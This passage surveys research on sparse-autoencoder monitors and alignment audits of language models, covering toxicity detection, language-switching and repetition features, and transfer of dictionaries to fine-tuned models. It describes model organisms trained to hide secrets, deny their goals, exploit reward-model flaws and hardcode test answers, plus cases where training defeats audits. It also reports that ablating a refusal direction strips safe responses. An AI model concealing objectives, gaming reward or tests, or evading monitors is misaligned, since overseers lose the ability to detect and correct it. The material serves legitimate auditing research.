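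Only the 27B model has dictionaries for its instruction-tuned version. To monitor the chat version of any of the other six models, an outsider has to use a dictionary trained on different weights or find another dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs that an outside team trained on public text for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

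According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, the company trained the SAEs on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data. It left out activations with extremely large norms because they made training unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that Alibaba did not publish the cutoff. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these activations mostly occur on the first token of a text, so a monitor that encodes every token will give the SAE some activations unlike any in its training data. If a feature misfires on the first token of every text, a rule that checks whether it fires anywhere in a text will count it as active in all of them. Skipping the first token should avoid most of this.

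Most of the Qwen-Scope report is about developing models, for example by steering them, finding redundant benchmarks and writing safety training data. Deng and colleagues mention monitoring for deception and hidden objectives only as future work. The toxicity classifier is the closest the report comes to a working monitor.

### How the classifier chooses its features

The researchers used a public collection of toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages. For each language, they took 4,000 texts for choosing features and 1,000 for testing. Half of each set was toxic. They passed the texts through Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and encoded every token at every layer.

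A feature counts as firing on a text if its strength is above zero on at least one token. The researchers rank features by $\Delta_f$, the share of toxic texts on which a feature fires minus the share of clean texts on which it fires, as Spanioli and David did. They keep the $K$ features with the largest $\Delta_f$ at a given layer, where $K$ is 1, 2, 5 or 10. They classify a new text as toxic if any of these features fires on any token. This method doesn't require reading feature labels or fitting weights.

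The ranking does not quite suit the rule that follows it. Suppose a dictionary contains these three features:

| | Fires on toxic texts | Fires on clean texts | $\Delta_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 80% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Feature B | 95% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Feature C | 15% | 0% | 0.15 |

With $K = 1$, the classifier uses feature A and has an F1 of about 0.86. With $K = 2$, it adds feature B, flags at least 75% of clean texts, and has an F1 below 0.73. Feature C would have been the better addition because it raises no false alarms and could lift F1 to as much as 0.95.

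This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues gained little from using more than a few features. They conclude that the toxicity signal is concentrated in a handful of features, whereas Gallifant and colleagues suspected that multilingual toxicity is spread over many. The plateau doesn't show which view is right, because a useful but noisy feature does more harm than good under an any-feature rule but might still help a classifier that weights the features.

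### Choosing a layer and finding enough examples

Each layer gives a separate classifier, so an outsider also has to pick a layer. The report's shortcut is to take the layer whose best feature has the largest $\Delta_f$. This layer was usually the best one on the test texts, or close to it.

Where no single layer had a strong signal, the researchers took the best feature from each of several layers and flagged a text if any of them fired. This helped most in the harder languages. Each extra layer adds computation, because a TopK monitor has to run that layer's whole encoder. For Qwen3-8B, this takes $4{,}096 \times 65{,}536$, or about 268 million, multiplications per token for each layer. Monitoring one layer adds roughly 3% to the computation needed to run the model, and monitoring five adds about 16%. An outsider could avoid most of this added computation by replacing TopK with a fixed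 threshold, as Tillman and Mossing did, but would then have to test the classifier again.

The method can choose features from few examples. With a tenth of the data (200 toxic texts per language instead of 2,000), it kept about 99% of its average F1 over the 13 languages. That average uses the layer that did best on the test texts in each language, so the 200 texts do not include the data needed to choose a layer. The shortcut would probably handle that choice, but the report does not combine it with the smaller sample.

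### The English score and the missing baseline

On English text, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models, in the middle-to-late layers. The researchers tried every layer with four values of $K$ and picked the best scores on the test texts, so these scores slightly overstate the method's performance.

An F1 of 0.90 is also less impressive when half of the texts are toxic, because a classifier that flags everything would score 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. With that balance, an F1 of 0.90 is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0 to 22%. A classifier that caught 90% of toxic texts and flagged 10% of clean ones would score 0.90, but on a website where 1% of messages are toxic, only about 8% of its alerts would be right.

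The classifier gives a yes or no instead of a score, so the operator has no obvious way to reduce false alarms. Requiring a feature to fire above some minimum strength would give the operator a way to do so. The researchers included such a minimum in their formula but set it to zero.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Deng and colleagues do not compare the classifier with any other method. They did not train a linear probe on the same texts, ask the model whether a text was toxic, or try an ordinary moderation classifier or a list of swear words. They argue for using SAE features instead of training a classifier because the features need little labelled data, and Alibaba Cloud advertises the savings in annotation. But a probe might do as well with the same 200 toxic texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no advantage on average at any amount of training data, and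 without a baseline there is no reason to think Qwen-Scope is an exception.

### English features in other languages

A company's labelled examples may be in English while its users write in a dozen other languages. To test this case, the researchers chose features using English texts and applied them unchanged to the other 12 languages.

The English features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but much worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Qwen3-8B did better and more consistently across languages than Qwen3-1.7B, and its best layers were deeper. The report charts the score for each language but does not give the numbers, so an outsider who needs a minimum recall in Hindi, for example, will have to measure it. The charted scores should again be compared with 0.67.

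The researchers also chose ten features separately for each language and measured the overlap between pairs of lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with five features in common would score $5/15$, or about 0.33. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and between related languages, particularly European ones.

These results are more encouraging than those for the "living room" feature in Gemma Scope, which did not fire on French. At least some of the toxicity features must respond to more than particular English words. It would still be a mistake to treat them as a general detector of hostility. A company with many Amharic users should collect a few hundred labelled Amharic texts and use them to choose the features again. The report's results suggest that this is enough data for the method.

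### An early warning of language switching

Multilingual models sometimes switch to the wrong language, for example by putting Chinese words into an English answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on the report's larger dataset, 0.81% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses and 0.96% of Qwen3-8B's contained unwanted Chinese.

To find a feature for Chinese, Deng and colleagues subtracted each feature's average strength on all other languages from its average on Chinese and took the features with the largest difference. They then lined up responses that had switched to Chinese at the first Chinese token. The feature's value, measured before the SAE sets weak features to zero, rose over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch. They saw this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families.

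The feature also seems to help cause the switch. Subtracting its direction from the residual stream at the token just before the first Chinese token made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature made almost no difference.

An outsider could use this rise as an alarm with very little computation, since calculating the value before TopK requires only one row of the encoder. But the researchers measured the rise only in responses that did switch. They do not report how often the value rises without a switch, which determines the false-alarm rate. It might well rise when a user asks for a translation or mentions a Chinese book.

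A language switch is simpler to detect from the text itself. Chinese, Russian and Korean, the three languages in the report's experiments, don't use the Latin alphabet, so a few lines of code can find the first Chinese character in an English answer. The feature's only advantage is that it detects the switch a few tokens earlier. That could help a host prevent the switch, but not an auditor reading logs, who already has the Chinese text.

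Alibaba's researchers mainly used the feature in training, to reduce unwanted switching to Chinese. They penalized high values of the feature on text in other languages, which cut the switching rate from 0.81% to 0.22% in the small model and from 0.96% to 0.66% in the larger one. This kind of training may make the feature unreliable for monitoring, because a model that has learned to keep the feature low might still occasionally switch languages without the feature rising. The report does not test this, and an outsider may not know which features a developer has trained against.

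### Features for endless repetition

Models can also get stuck repeating the same passage until they reach their length limit. To find the features involved, the researchers collected such responses and compared each feature's strength at the first and last appearances of each repeated token. Because the token is the same both times, a change in strength is more likely to come from the repetition than from the token itself. They kept the features whose strength increased the most.

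Activations of the repetition features rose sharply when a loop began and stayed high, but remained near zero in a normal response. Strengthening the features made Qwen3-8B repeat itself, and suppressing them reduced repetition. For monitoring, however, avoiding false alarms matters more than this causal effect, and the features also fired strongly when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The researchers had expected separate features for harmless and endless repetition but did not find them.

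An operator could wait until the feature has stayed high for several hundred tokens, since most harmless repetition ends sooner. By then, a program that looks for repeated passages would have found the loop in the text.

### What outsiders have tested

No outside group appears to have repeated the toxicity test, though researchers have used Qwen-Scope in other ways. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well six of the SAEs reconstruct Qwen3-8B's activations, which is not a test of detection.

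The closest independent test comes from *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), a paper from the University of Passau. It compares ways of detecting a concept chosen in advance, using published SAEs for ten models, including Qwen-Scope's for Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Its 15 tasks include gender, religion, emotion, language and repetition, but not toxicity.

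For each concept they picked the single SAE feature that detected it best on validation data. The main rival was a direction $d$ that takes no more training than the toxicity classifier does. It is the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on matched examples without it. The score of a new activation $x$ is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d \cdot x}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}.$$

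Averaged over the ten models, this direction detected the concepts better than the SAE features did. Only two of the ten models used Qwen-Scope, so the average is weak evidence about Alibaba's dictionaries. The result still weakens the argument that SAE features are worth using because they need no training, since computing the direction by subtracting two averages needs none either. However, Drechsel and Herbold allowed only one feature per concept, and a short list of features like the one in the toxicity classifier might have done better.

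Two of their tasks are close to Alibaba's: telling positive from negative emotion, and identifying whether text was English, French or German. The emotion task, perhaps the nearest to toxicity, was one of the two hardest overall, and for some models the SAEs had no usable feature for it. The three languages share an alphabet, so checking for foreign characters would not help much, and a good language feature would be more valuable than it is for Chinese. The repetition task, in which the model continued prompts such as "yes yes yes", was much simpler than a real loop.

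Options for looking up what a feature responds to are limited. In June 2026, the *Qwen Scope* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, showed a dictionary for one layer of Qwen3.5-2B, and visitors could not run their own text through it. Repeating the toxicity test with a proper baseline would take more work than looking up a feature but little money, because the texts, models and dictionaries are all public and the smaller model has only 1.7 billion parameters. A researcher could build Drechsel and Herbold's direction from the same 4,000 texts per language, then compare it, a word list and a small moderation model with the SAE features at the same false-alarm rate.

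## Audits of fine-tuned models for hidden behaviour

The monitors described so far look for things their builders could name in advance, such as toxic text or a phone number, but an auditor often starts without knowing what to look for. Suppose our bank wants to adopt a version of Llama that another company has fine-tuned. Before deploying it, the bank wants to know whether the fine-tuning gave the model a hidden bias or goal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls such an investigation an alignment audit.

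To look for hidden behaviour with a dictionary, the auditor gives the model a range of prompts, records which features fire, ranks them and reads the labels of the highest-ranked ones. A feature about a foreign government that fires on questions about mortgages would give the auditor a hypothesis to test with more prompts. False leads are less of a problem in an audit than in monitoring, because each one wastes only a little time, while a monitor's false alarms recur every day.

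The auditor has no labelled examples of the hidden behaviour and so can't train a linear probe, which matched or beat the dictionary in most of the earlier comparisons. The simpler method that the dictionary has to beat here is questioning the model. Questioning is unusually powerful with an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls all the text it continues, including the first words of its answer.

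Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to hide something they have chosen, then checking whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it.

### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret:

- A secret word. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it.
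- The user's gender. Another Gemma 2 9B answers as if every user is female, or every user male, but denies knowing the user's gender.
- A hidden instruction. A fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but won't say what they mean.

The researchers used Gemma Scope for the Gemma models and Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary for Llama. Three of them had helped make Gemma Scope, so only the Llama test used a dictionary from an independent supplier. They gave the auditor, a small language model, the type of secret to look for, one prompt, the audited model's answer and the output of one tool. It then had to guess the secret.

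One of these audits began with the prompt "Clue me in." The model answered that its word was a metal and a colour, resisted rust and had interested alchemists. The researchers took the activations at the markers that open the assistant's turn, before the answer begins, and encoded them with the dictionary. They scored each feature by

$$\text{score} = a \cdot \log(1/d),$$

where $a$ is the feature's average strength on the chosen tokens and $d$ is the share of tokens in general text on which it fires. The second factor pushes down features that fire everywhere. Suppose a punctuation feature has an average strength of 10 and fires on half of all tokens, while a gold feature has an average strength of 3 and fires on one token in 10,000. The punctuation feature scores $10 \cdot \log 2 \approx 6.9$ and the gold feature $3 \cdot \log 10{,}000 \approx 27.6$.

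The top-ranked feature in the real list had a label about artificial intelligence. The third was about valuable materials, "particularly gold", and four more of the top 50 labels mentioned gold. Over many such trials, an auditor that read the 50 labels named the secret word 62% of the time, compared with 42% from the hints alone. When the researchers checked this by giving the auditor labels taken in the same way from the original Gemma, its success rate fell to 19%, so the useful information had come from the fine-tuning.

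The logit lens, which needs no dictionary, was a better way to find the word and raised the rate to 84%. It converts a middle-layer activation directly into the model's predictions for the next token.

### When the model refuses to answer

Hints make the secret word fairly easy to guess, so Cywiński and colleagues also tested prompts that demanded the secret outright. The model usually refused these, which gave the auditor no information. The table gives the auditor's success rate with each tool, except in the last column. There the hidden instruction is a whole phrase, so the column gives a similarity score from 0 to 100 for the best of five guesses.

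| Extra information for the auditor | User's gender | Secret word | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | 13 |
| Labels of top SAE features | 87% | 1% | 26 |
| Words closest to each top feature's direction | 61% | 3% | 42 |
| Logit lens | 66% | 4% | 21 |
| Words closest to the raw activation | 58% | 3% | 52 |
| Answer with its first words supplied | 95% | 4% | 96 |
| Text the model writes in the user's place | 98% | 7% | 97 |

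Prefilling means supplying the first words of a model's answer. For the gender model, the researchers began the reply with a sentence saying that the model would now reveal the user's gender, and the model continued from there. In the last method, the model writes the user's next message. It often reveals the secret there, because secrecy training mostly teaches it to hide the secret in the assistant's replies.

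The dictionary's best result was 87% on gender, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of this result may come from the auditor first selecting the gender-related features, a step it did not take for the logit lens. The prompting methods still did better, and they do not need access to activations.

But Cywiński and colleagues also had help that a real auditor would lack. They tried ten prefilled openings on a validation set and kept the best. When the secret was gender, the success rate ranged from 45% to 88% depending on the wording, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which opening works best. Every opening also mentioned the type of secret.

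None of the methods worked well for extracting the secret word. The activation-based tools probably failed because the model can refuse without representing the word in its activations. Prefilling failed because the training had suppressed the English word, so the model often gave a wrong one. When the researchers prefilled the answer and asked for the word in another language, the model revealed it far more often.

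### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In these tests the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

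The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could talk to the target and use one other tool. It ended each run with ten predictions of the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them was correct. Each tool had 16 runs on each model, or 896 in total.

The SAE tool used Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary to encode the model's activations on 50 general prompts, and took the 50 strongest features at each token. Another language model then removed features with labels about grammar or formatting, as well as tokens whose features had no common theme.

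| Auditor's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and SAE features | Little better than conversation only |
| Many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Many messages written in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

For the last three methods, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without this help, the agent used the methods badly and succeeded no more often than with conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues show the SAE tool's success rate only in a chart, but write that the tool gave little benefit on any type of model. Sam Marks, who had disputed the DeepMind team's test of SAE probes, co-authored both this study and the one by Cywiński and colleagues, so the poor results did not come from researchers who had dismissed dictionaries.

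The dictionary did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent followed these up by asking the model about specific policies, and noticed that it was biased against regulation only when the subject was AI.

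This is the clearest case of a published dictionary leading an auditor to an unknown behaviour, but it deserves some caution. If the tool had made no difference, a gap this large would have a calculated chance of about 1% in any one model, but the researchers picked this example from 56 models. The model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune their tools, including the filter on SAE features. Other tools did better on it. For example, prefilling with varied prompts found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

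The test also put dictionaries at a disadvantage because the agent received a fixed list of features from 50 general prompts and could not run new text through the dictionary. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. General prompts are unlikely to trigger this, and no activation-based tool helped to find it. A person with the same dictionary could have written prompts from invented users at several companies and compared the features that activated. None of these experiments ranked features by how much they had changed from the original model, which an auditor who can download the original could easily do.

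The developer's training method mattered as much as the auditor's tools. When a model had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Models trained to have one narrow quirk may also be easier to audit than models with accidental faults. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model almost entirely on its secret, which made activation-based tools look unrealistically good. They later added ten times as much unrelated chat.

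### The replication of Anthropic's auditing game

Prompting is less effective when the developer has trained the model to resist it. In Anthropic's original auditing game, three of four research teams found the hidden objective of a model that exploited flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Outsiders couldn't download the model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made an open version from Llama 3.3 70B.

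Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing about 50 things that reward models supposedly favour by mistake, such as unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations. They then rewarded the model for doing these things and for hiding its reason. The trained model's odd behaviour is visible in its answers. When asked about its hidden goal, it said it had none, but it also used an unnecessary decimal place in saying that July has 31.0 days.

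The model almost never revealed its secret when an automated questioner pressed it over several turns, even when the questioner supplied the start of the model's answers or had been given the secret. Having the model write the user's messages also failed, although this had been the best method in the tests by Cywiński and colleagues.

The researchers then used Goodfire's dictionary to add up each feature's strength at the assistant token over all the prompts in one of the training sets, and examined the top 20 features. One of them, feature 30277, fired where the model misbehaved, whether it was quoting a country's population in brackets or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents. This suggests that the model had linked its odd habits to a common cause, and that a dictionary trained on the original Llama could still detect that link.

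The audit was not blind, however, because the researchers knew the hidden objective when they examined the 20 features. They say they are unsure whether the discovery would have helped a team that didn't know it. The audit also produced no success rate to compare with the near-zero rate for prompting. In the original Llama, feature 30277 fired mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry, and an auditor who saw a label about chemistry would probably have skipped it.

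### How a label misleads an auditor

A language model usually writes a feature's label from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that these labels are often broad summaries of words that happen to appear together. They also cite evidence that showing the language model more context can make its descriptions vaguer.

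The scoring methods described earlier test whether someone who has only the label can predict where the feature fires. A label can pass that test on ordinary text and still be wrong for a fine-tuned model, which may well be true of feature 30277. The test also doesn't measure how the feature affects the model's output.

The list from the "gold" audit shows how much this can matter. Cywiński and colleagues published both the label of each feature and the words closest to its direction:

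| Rank | Label | Closest words |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Terms related to yellow fever and associated viruses | yellow |
| 12 | Transformation or change in science | alchemy, alchemist |
| 18 | References to gold in various contexts | gold |
| 20 | Statements about production and network agreements | declined, refused, refusal |

The yellow fever label is too narrow and could lead an auditor to look for a secret about disease. The label about transformation is too vague to suggest alchemy. The last label, about network agreements, is the most worrying because it describes a feature for refusing. That feature is a valuable clue in a model fine-tuned to conceal a secret, but few auditors would investigate it under that label.

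Looking up the closest words is therefore a useful second check, since it takes little compute and needs no example text. Liu and Deng developed a version that also covers the words a feature responds to. To find the words a feature promotes, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features pointed to a coherent group of words, so the check is inconclusive for most features. They tested the coherent features by removing them while the model was running. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a coherent feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparison feature did.

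A feature's label and its closest words can disagree and both be right, because a feature may fire on one kind of text and make the model more likely to write another. When they disagree, the auditor should read some passages on which the feature fires, in both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Labels gave 87% for gender, while the words closest to a feature gave 61%. The likely reason is that a label can describe a general idea such as womanhood, while the closest words can include terms for both genders. Labels did worse than the closest words for the secret word and the hidden instruction, where the auditor had to name exact words. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the closest words are more useful for all three kinds of secret, but their results for gender don't support this.

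An auditing agent may miss a hidden behaviour even when a feature's label is accurate. One *AuditBench* model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool returned a closely related feature, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked only general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with prompting tools, and suspect that better agents would make better use of the evidence.

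### Replacing the list with sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described a tool that produces text about an activation directly, without a dictionary or labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, takes an activation $x$ and writes a few short paragraphs $z$ about it. The other copy, $R$, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $x$, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error

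$$\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(x).$$

The text thus serves the same purpose as the feature list in an SAE. To score well, $V$ must include in the text the information $R$ needs to reconstruct the activation. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise $V$ for drifting too far during the main training. The finished tools account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations (an FVU of 0.2–0.4).

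Such a tool, known as an NLA, can describe a combination of ideas even when no dictionary has a feature for it. The researchers used one on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language.

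The main weakness of NLAs is that their explanations can contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. SAE features can also have misleading labels, but there is no doubt about whether a feature fired or how strongly.

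Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing benchmark had an AI agent investigate the misaligned model from Anthropic's original auditing game. Agents with an NLA found the root cause of the misalignment more often than the baselines did. Earlier agents had needed access to the data that made the model misaligned, but agents with an NLA could succeed without it. This is a good result on a hard task, but it concerns one model, and the method's developers ran the test.

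*AuditBench* includes activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They are similar to NLAs, which the benchmark does not include. Activation oracles beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while SAEs helped little. On the model that opposed AI regulation, the oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for the SAE tool. An auditing agent therefore seems to work better with readable sentences than with lists of labels. The prompting tools with varied inputs still had the highest success rates overall.

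Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained NLAs for several open models, which people can try on Neuronpedia. An auditor whose model is among them should probably read the NLA's explanations before searching a dictionary. For other models, someone would have to train $V$, which is as large as the model, and the shorter $R$. This would take much more work than running a published encoder.

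NLAs are less suitable for the steps that follow. Writing a 200-token explanation of one activation takes about as much computation as having the model write 200 tokens, while an SAE encoder usually adds a few percent to the computation for a single pass. Because $V$ samples its words at random, the same activation can produce a different explanation each time. An auditor who suspects a bias and wants to know how often it appears in 100,000 logged responses needs a measurement that can be counted and compared. An SAE feature provides this, as does a linear probe once the audit has produced examples to train it on.

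## Using a dictionary on a model it was not trained for

The auditors in the previous section studied fine-tuned models using dictionaries trained on an earlier version. Other outsiders will often have to do the same, because a maker usually trains a dictionary for one set of weights, while hosts fine-tune the model, compress it and eventually replace it.

A new set of weights produces different activations for the same text. Whether a feature survives depends on the direction in which its activations move, as well as the distance. The feature in the first section's worked example had encoder row $(0.5, 1, -1)$, bias $-0.2$ and threshold 1.5, and it fired with strength 2.3 on the activation $(1, 2, 0)$. Suppose fine-tuning moves that activation by a distance of about 0.9. The effect on the feature could be any of these:

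| New activation | Weighted sum | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1.1, 0)$ | 1.4 | No |
| $(0.1, 2, 0)$ | 1.85 | Yes, but more weakly |
| $(1, 2.64, 0.64)$ | 2.3 | Yes, exactly as before |

### From the base model to the chat version

Instruction tuning usually does little harm to a dictionary's average performance. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to study the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but Google had published dictionaries only for the base version. When they replaced each model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions on 409,000 tokens of web text, the next-token prediction loss rose by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model, a difference of less than 3%.

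Both losses are high, though. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the probability of the correct next token falls to about 42% of its original value in the base model and 41% in the chat model. The comparison shows that instruction tuning added little to the loss, but it doesn't show that the dictionary reconstructed either model well.

At least some features kept their meaning in the chat model. Farrell and colleagues tried to make the model forget hazardous biology by choosing features that fired often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia, then setting them to a negative value whenever they fired. With 10 to 20 features, the model lost a significant share of its correct answers. The method worked much less well with the directions of random features, so the directions Google had learned from the base model still mattered.

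How well a dictionary works on another model can also depend on the depth of the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained one dictionary on the base version and another on the instruction-tuned version, then inserted each into the instruction-tuned model. The two had nearly identical effects at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at the deepest layer.

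When someone applies a base model's dictionary to a chat model, both the weights and the text differ from those it was trained on. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each change separately. They trained TopK dictionaries on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Switching from web text to chat text on the base model raised FVU by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which the researchers attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

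The text a dictionary was trained on can therefore matter more than the version of the model. This fits the harmful-intent test by Smith and colleagues, in which further training on chat data helped, and an earlier experiment cited in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025). In that experiment, a dictionary trained on chat data had a feature for refusing requests, while one trained on a general text collection did not.

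Google dealt with both changes when it made the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections and had each Gemma model write its own responses. They then trained the finished base dictionary further on the chat model's activations. Earlier DeepMind work had suggested that few features would need replacing, and starting from the base dictionary made training faster and more stable. It also lets outsiders compare the two dictionaries directly. A good label for a base feature is a sensible first guess for the chat feature trained from it.

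Alibaba says its base dictionaries are reasonable for most uses on later checkpoints. The average results support this, but a monitor relies on a few features, and those can change a lot even when the average barely changes.

### When different features fire

Galichin and colleagues looked for such changes by running the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model. They kept the tokens on which the two activations pointed in clearly different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. On each of them they compared the dictionary's error with the distance between the two models:

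$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary captured much of what instruction tuning had changed.

It did so with different features. Features active in both models made up only 10–50% of those active in at least one. With 100 active features in each model, the two shared only about 18 to 67. The researchers call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts in new situations instead of creating new ones.

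Some of this drift may be harmless to a monitor. In a TopK dictionary, a tiny change can swap a feature just above the cutoff for one just below it. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how easily this happens in public dictionaries for two small models and a variant of one of them. Setting a single feature to zero at one layer changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Most of these swaps won't affect a monitor whose alarm threshold is well above the cutoff. They do affect a count of shared features, because it treats a barely active feature the same as a very strong one.

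The results on refusal are harder to dismiss. Galichin and colleagues ranked the features of one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B by how much more strongly they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They did this for both the base model and the chat model, and the two top-64 lists shared only 5 features.

To test whether the lists mattered, the researchers combined the features' directions to approximate the direction that controls refusal, then removed that combination from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the features chosen on the chat model, but only to about 70% with those chosen on the base model. Part of the difference may come from where they read the activations. In the chat model they used the last token of the chat template, but the base model has no template, so they used a line break.

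Our bank can use a dictionary trained on the base model to monitor its chat assistant, but it should choose the features from the assistant's activations. A list chosen on the base model could leave out most of the features that respond to harmful requests in the chat model.

### Fine-tuning by a host

Hosts fine-tune models for many purposes, and a dictionary that works on one fine-tuned model may fail on another. In earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues, how well a dictionary transferred to a chat model depended on which language model the researchers used.

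*MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) studied the effect of fine-tuning data in a more controlled way, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven sets of factual questions. The sets differed in the share of facts that were new to the model, from 0 to 100%. The more new facts a model had trained on, the more often it gave wrong answers to other questions.

The researchers then applied published dictionaries, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, to the middle layer of each fine-tuned model. They looked for features whose average strength rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. To rule out chance results, they resampled the test questions 1,000 times and kept only the features that showed the same trend in every sample. Between 160 and 713 features met this test in each direction, or 0.5–2.2% of the dictionary.

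That is a small share, but a monitor may use many features. If 2.2% of features had shifted and a bank picked 20 at random, the chance of including at least one shifted feature would be $1 - 0.978^{20}$, or about 36%. The count also leaves out any feature that every fine-tuning run shifted by the same amount, because such a feature would show no trend across the seven training sets.

The shifts affected the models' answers. By strengthening or suppressing a single feature's direction, Dimakopoulos and colleagues recovered some of the knowledge a model seemed to have lost. The old dictionary was therefore still useful for finding out what fine-tuning had done, but an alarm threshold set before fine-tuning could be wrong afterwards.

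If fine-tuning has only made a feature weaker or stronger, changing the alarm threshold can compensate. Suppose a feature's strength was 3 on fraudulent responses and 1 on harmless ones, and the alarm threshold was 2. If fine-tuning cuts every strength by 30%, the values become 2.1 and 0.7, and a threshold of 1.4 separates them equally well. No threshold will help if the feature now responds to something else, as feature 30277 did in the replication of Anthropic's auditing game.

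### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They chose the weights with a method called WANDA, which scores each weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert,$$

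where $\lVert X_j \rVert$ measures how large the weight's input usually is. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 with an input of size 2 scores only 2. WANDA would remove the larger weight first, because it contributes less to the result.

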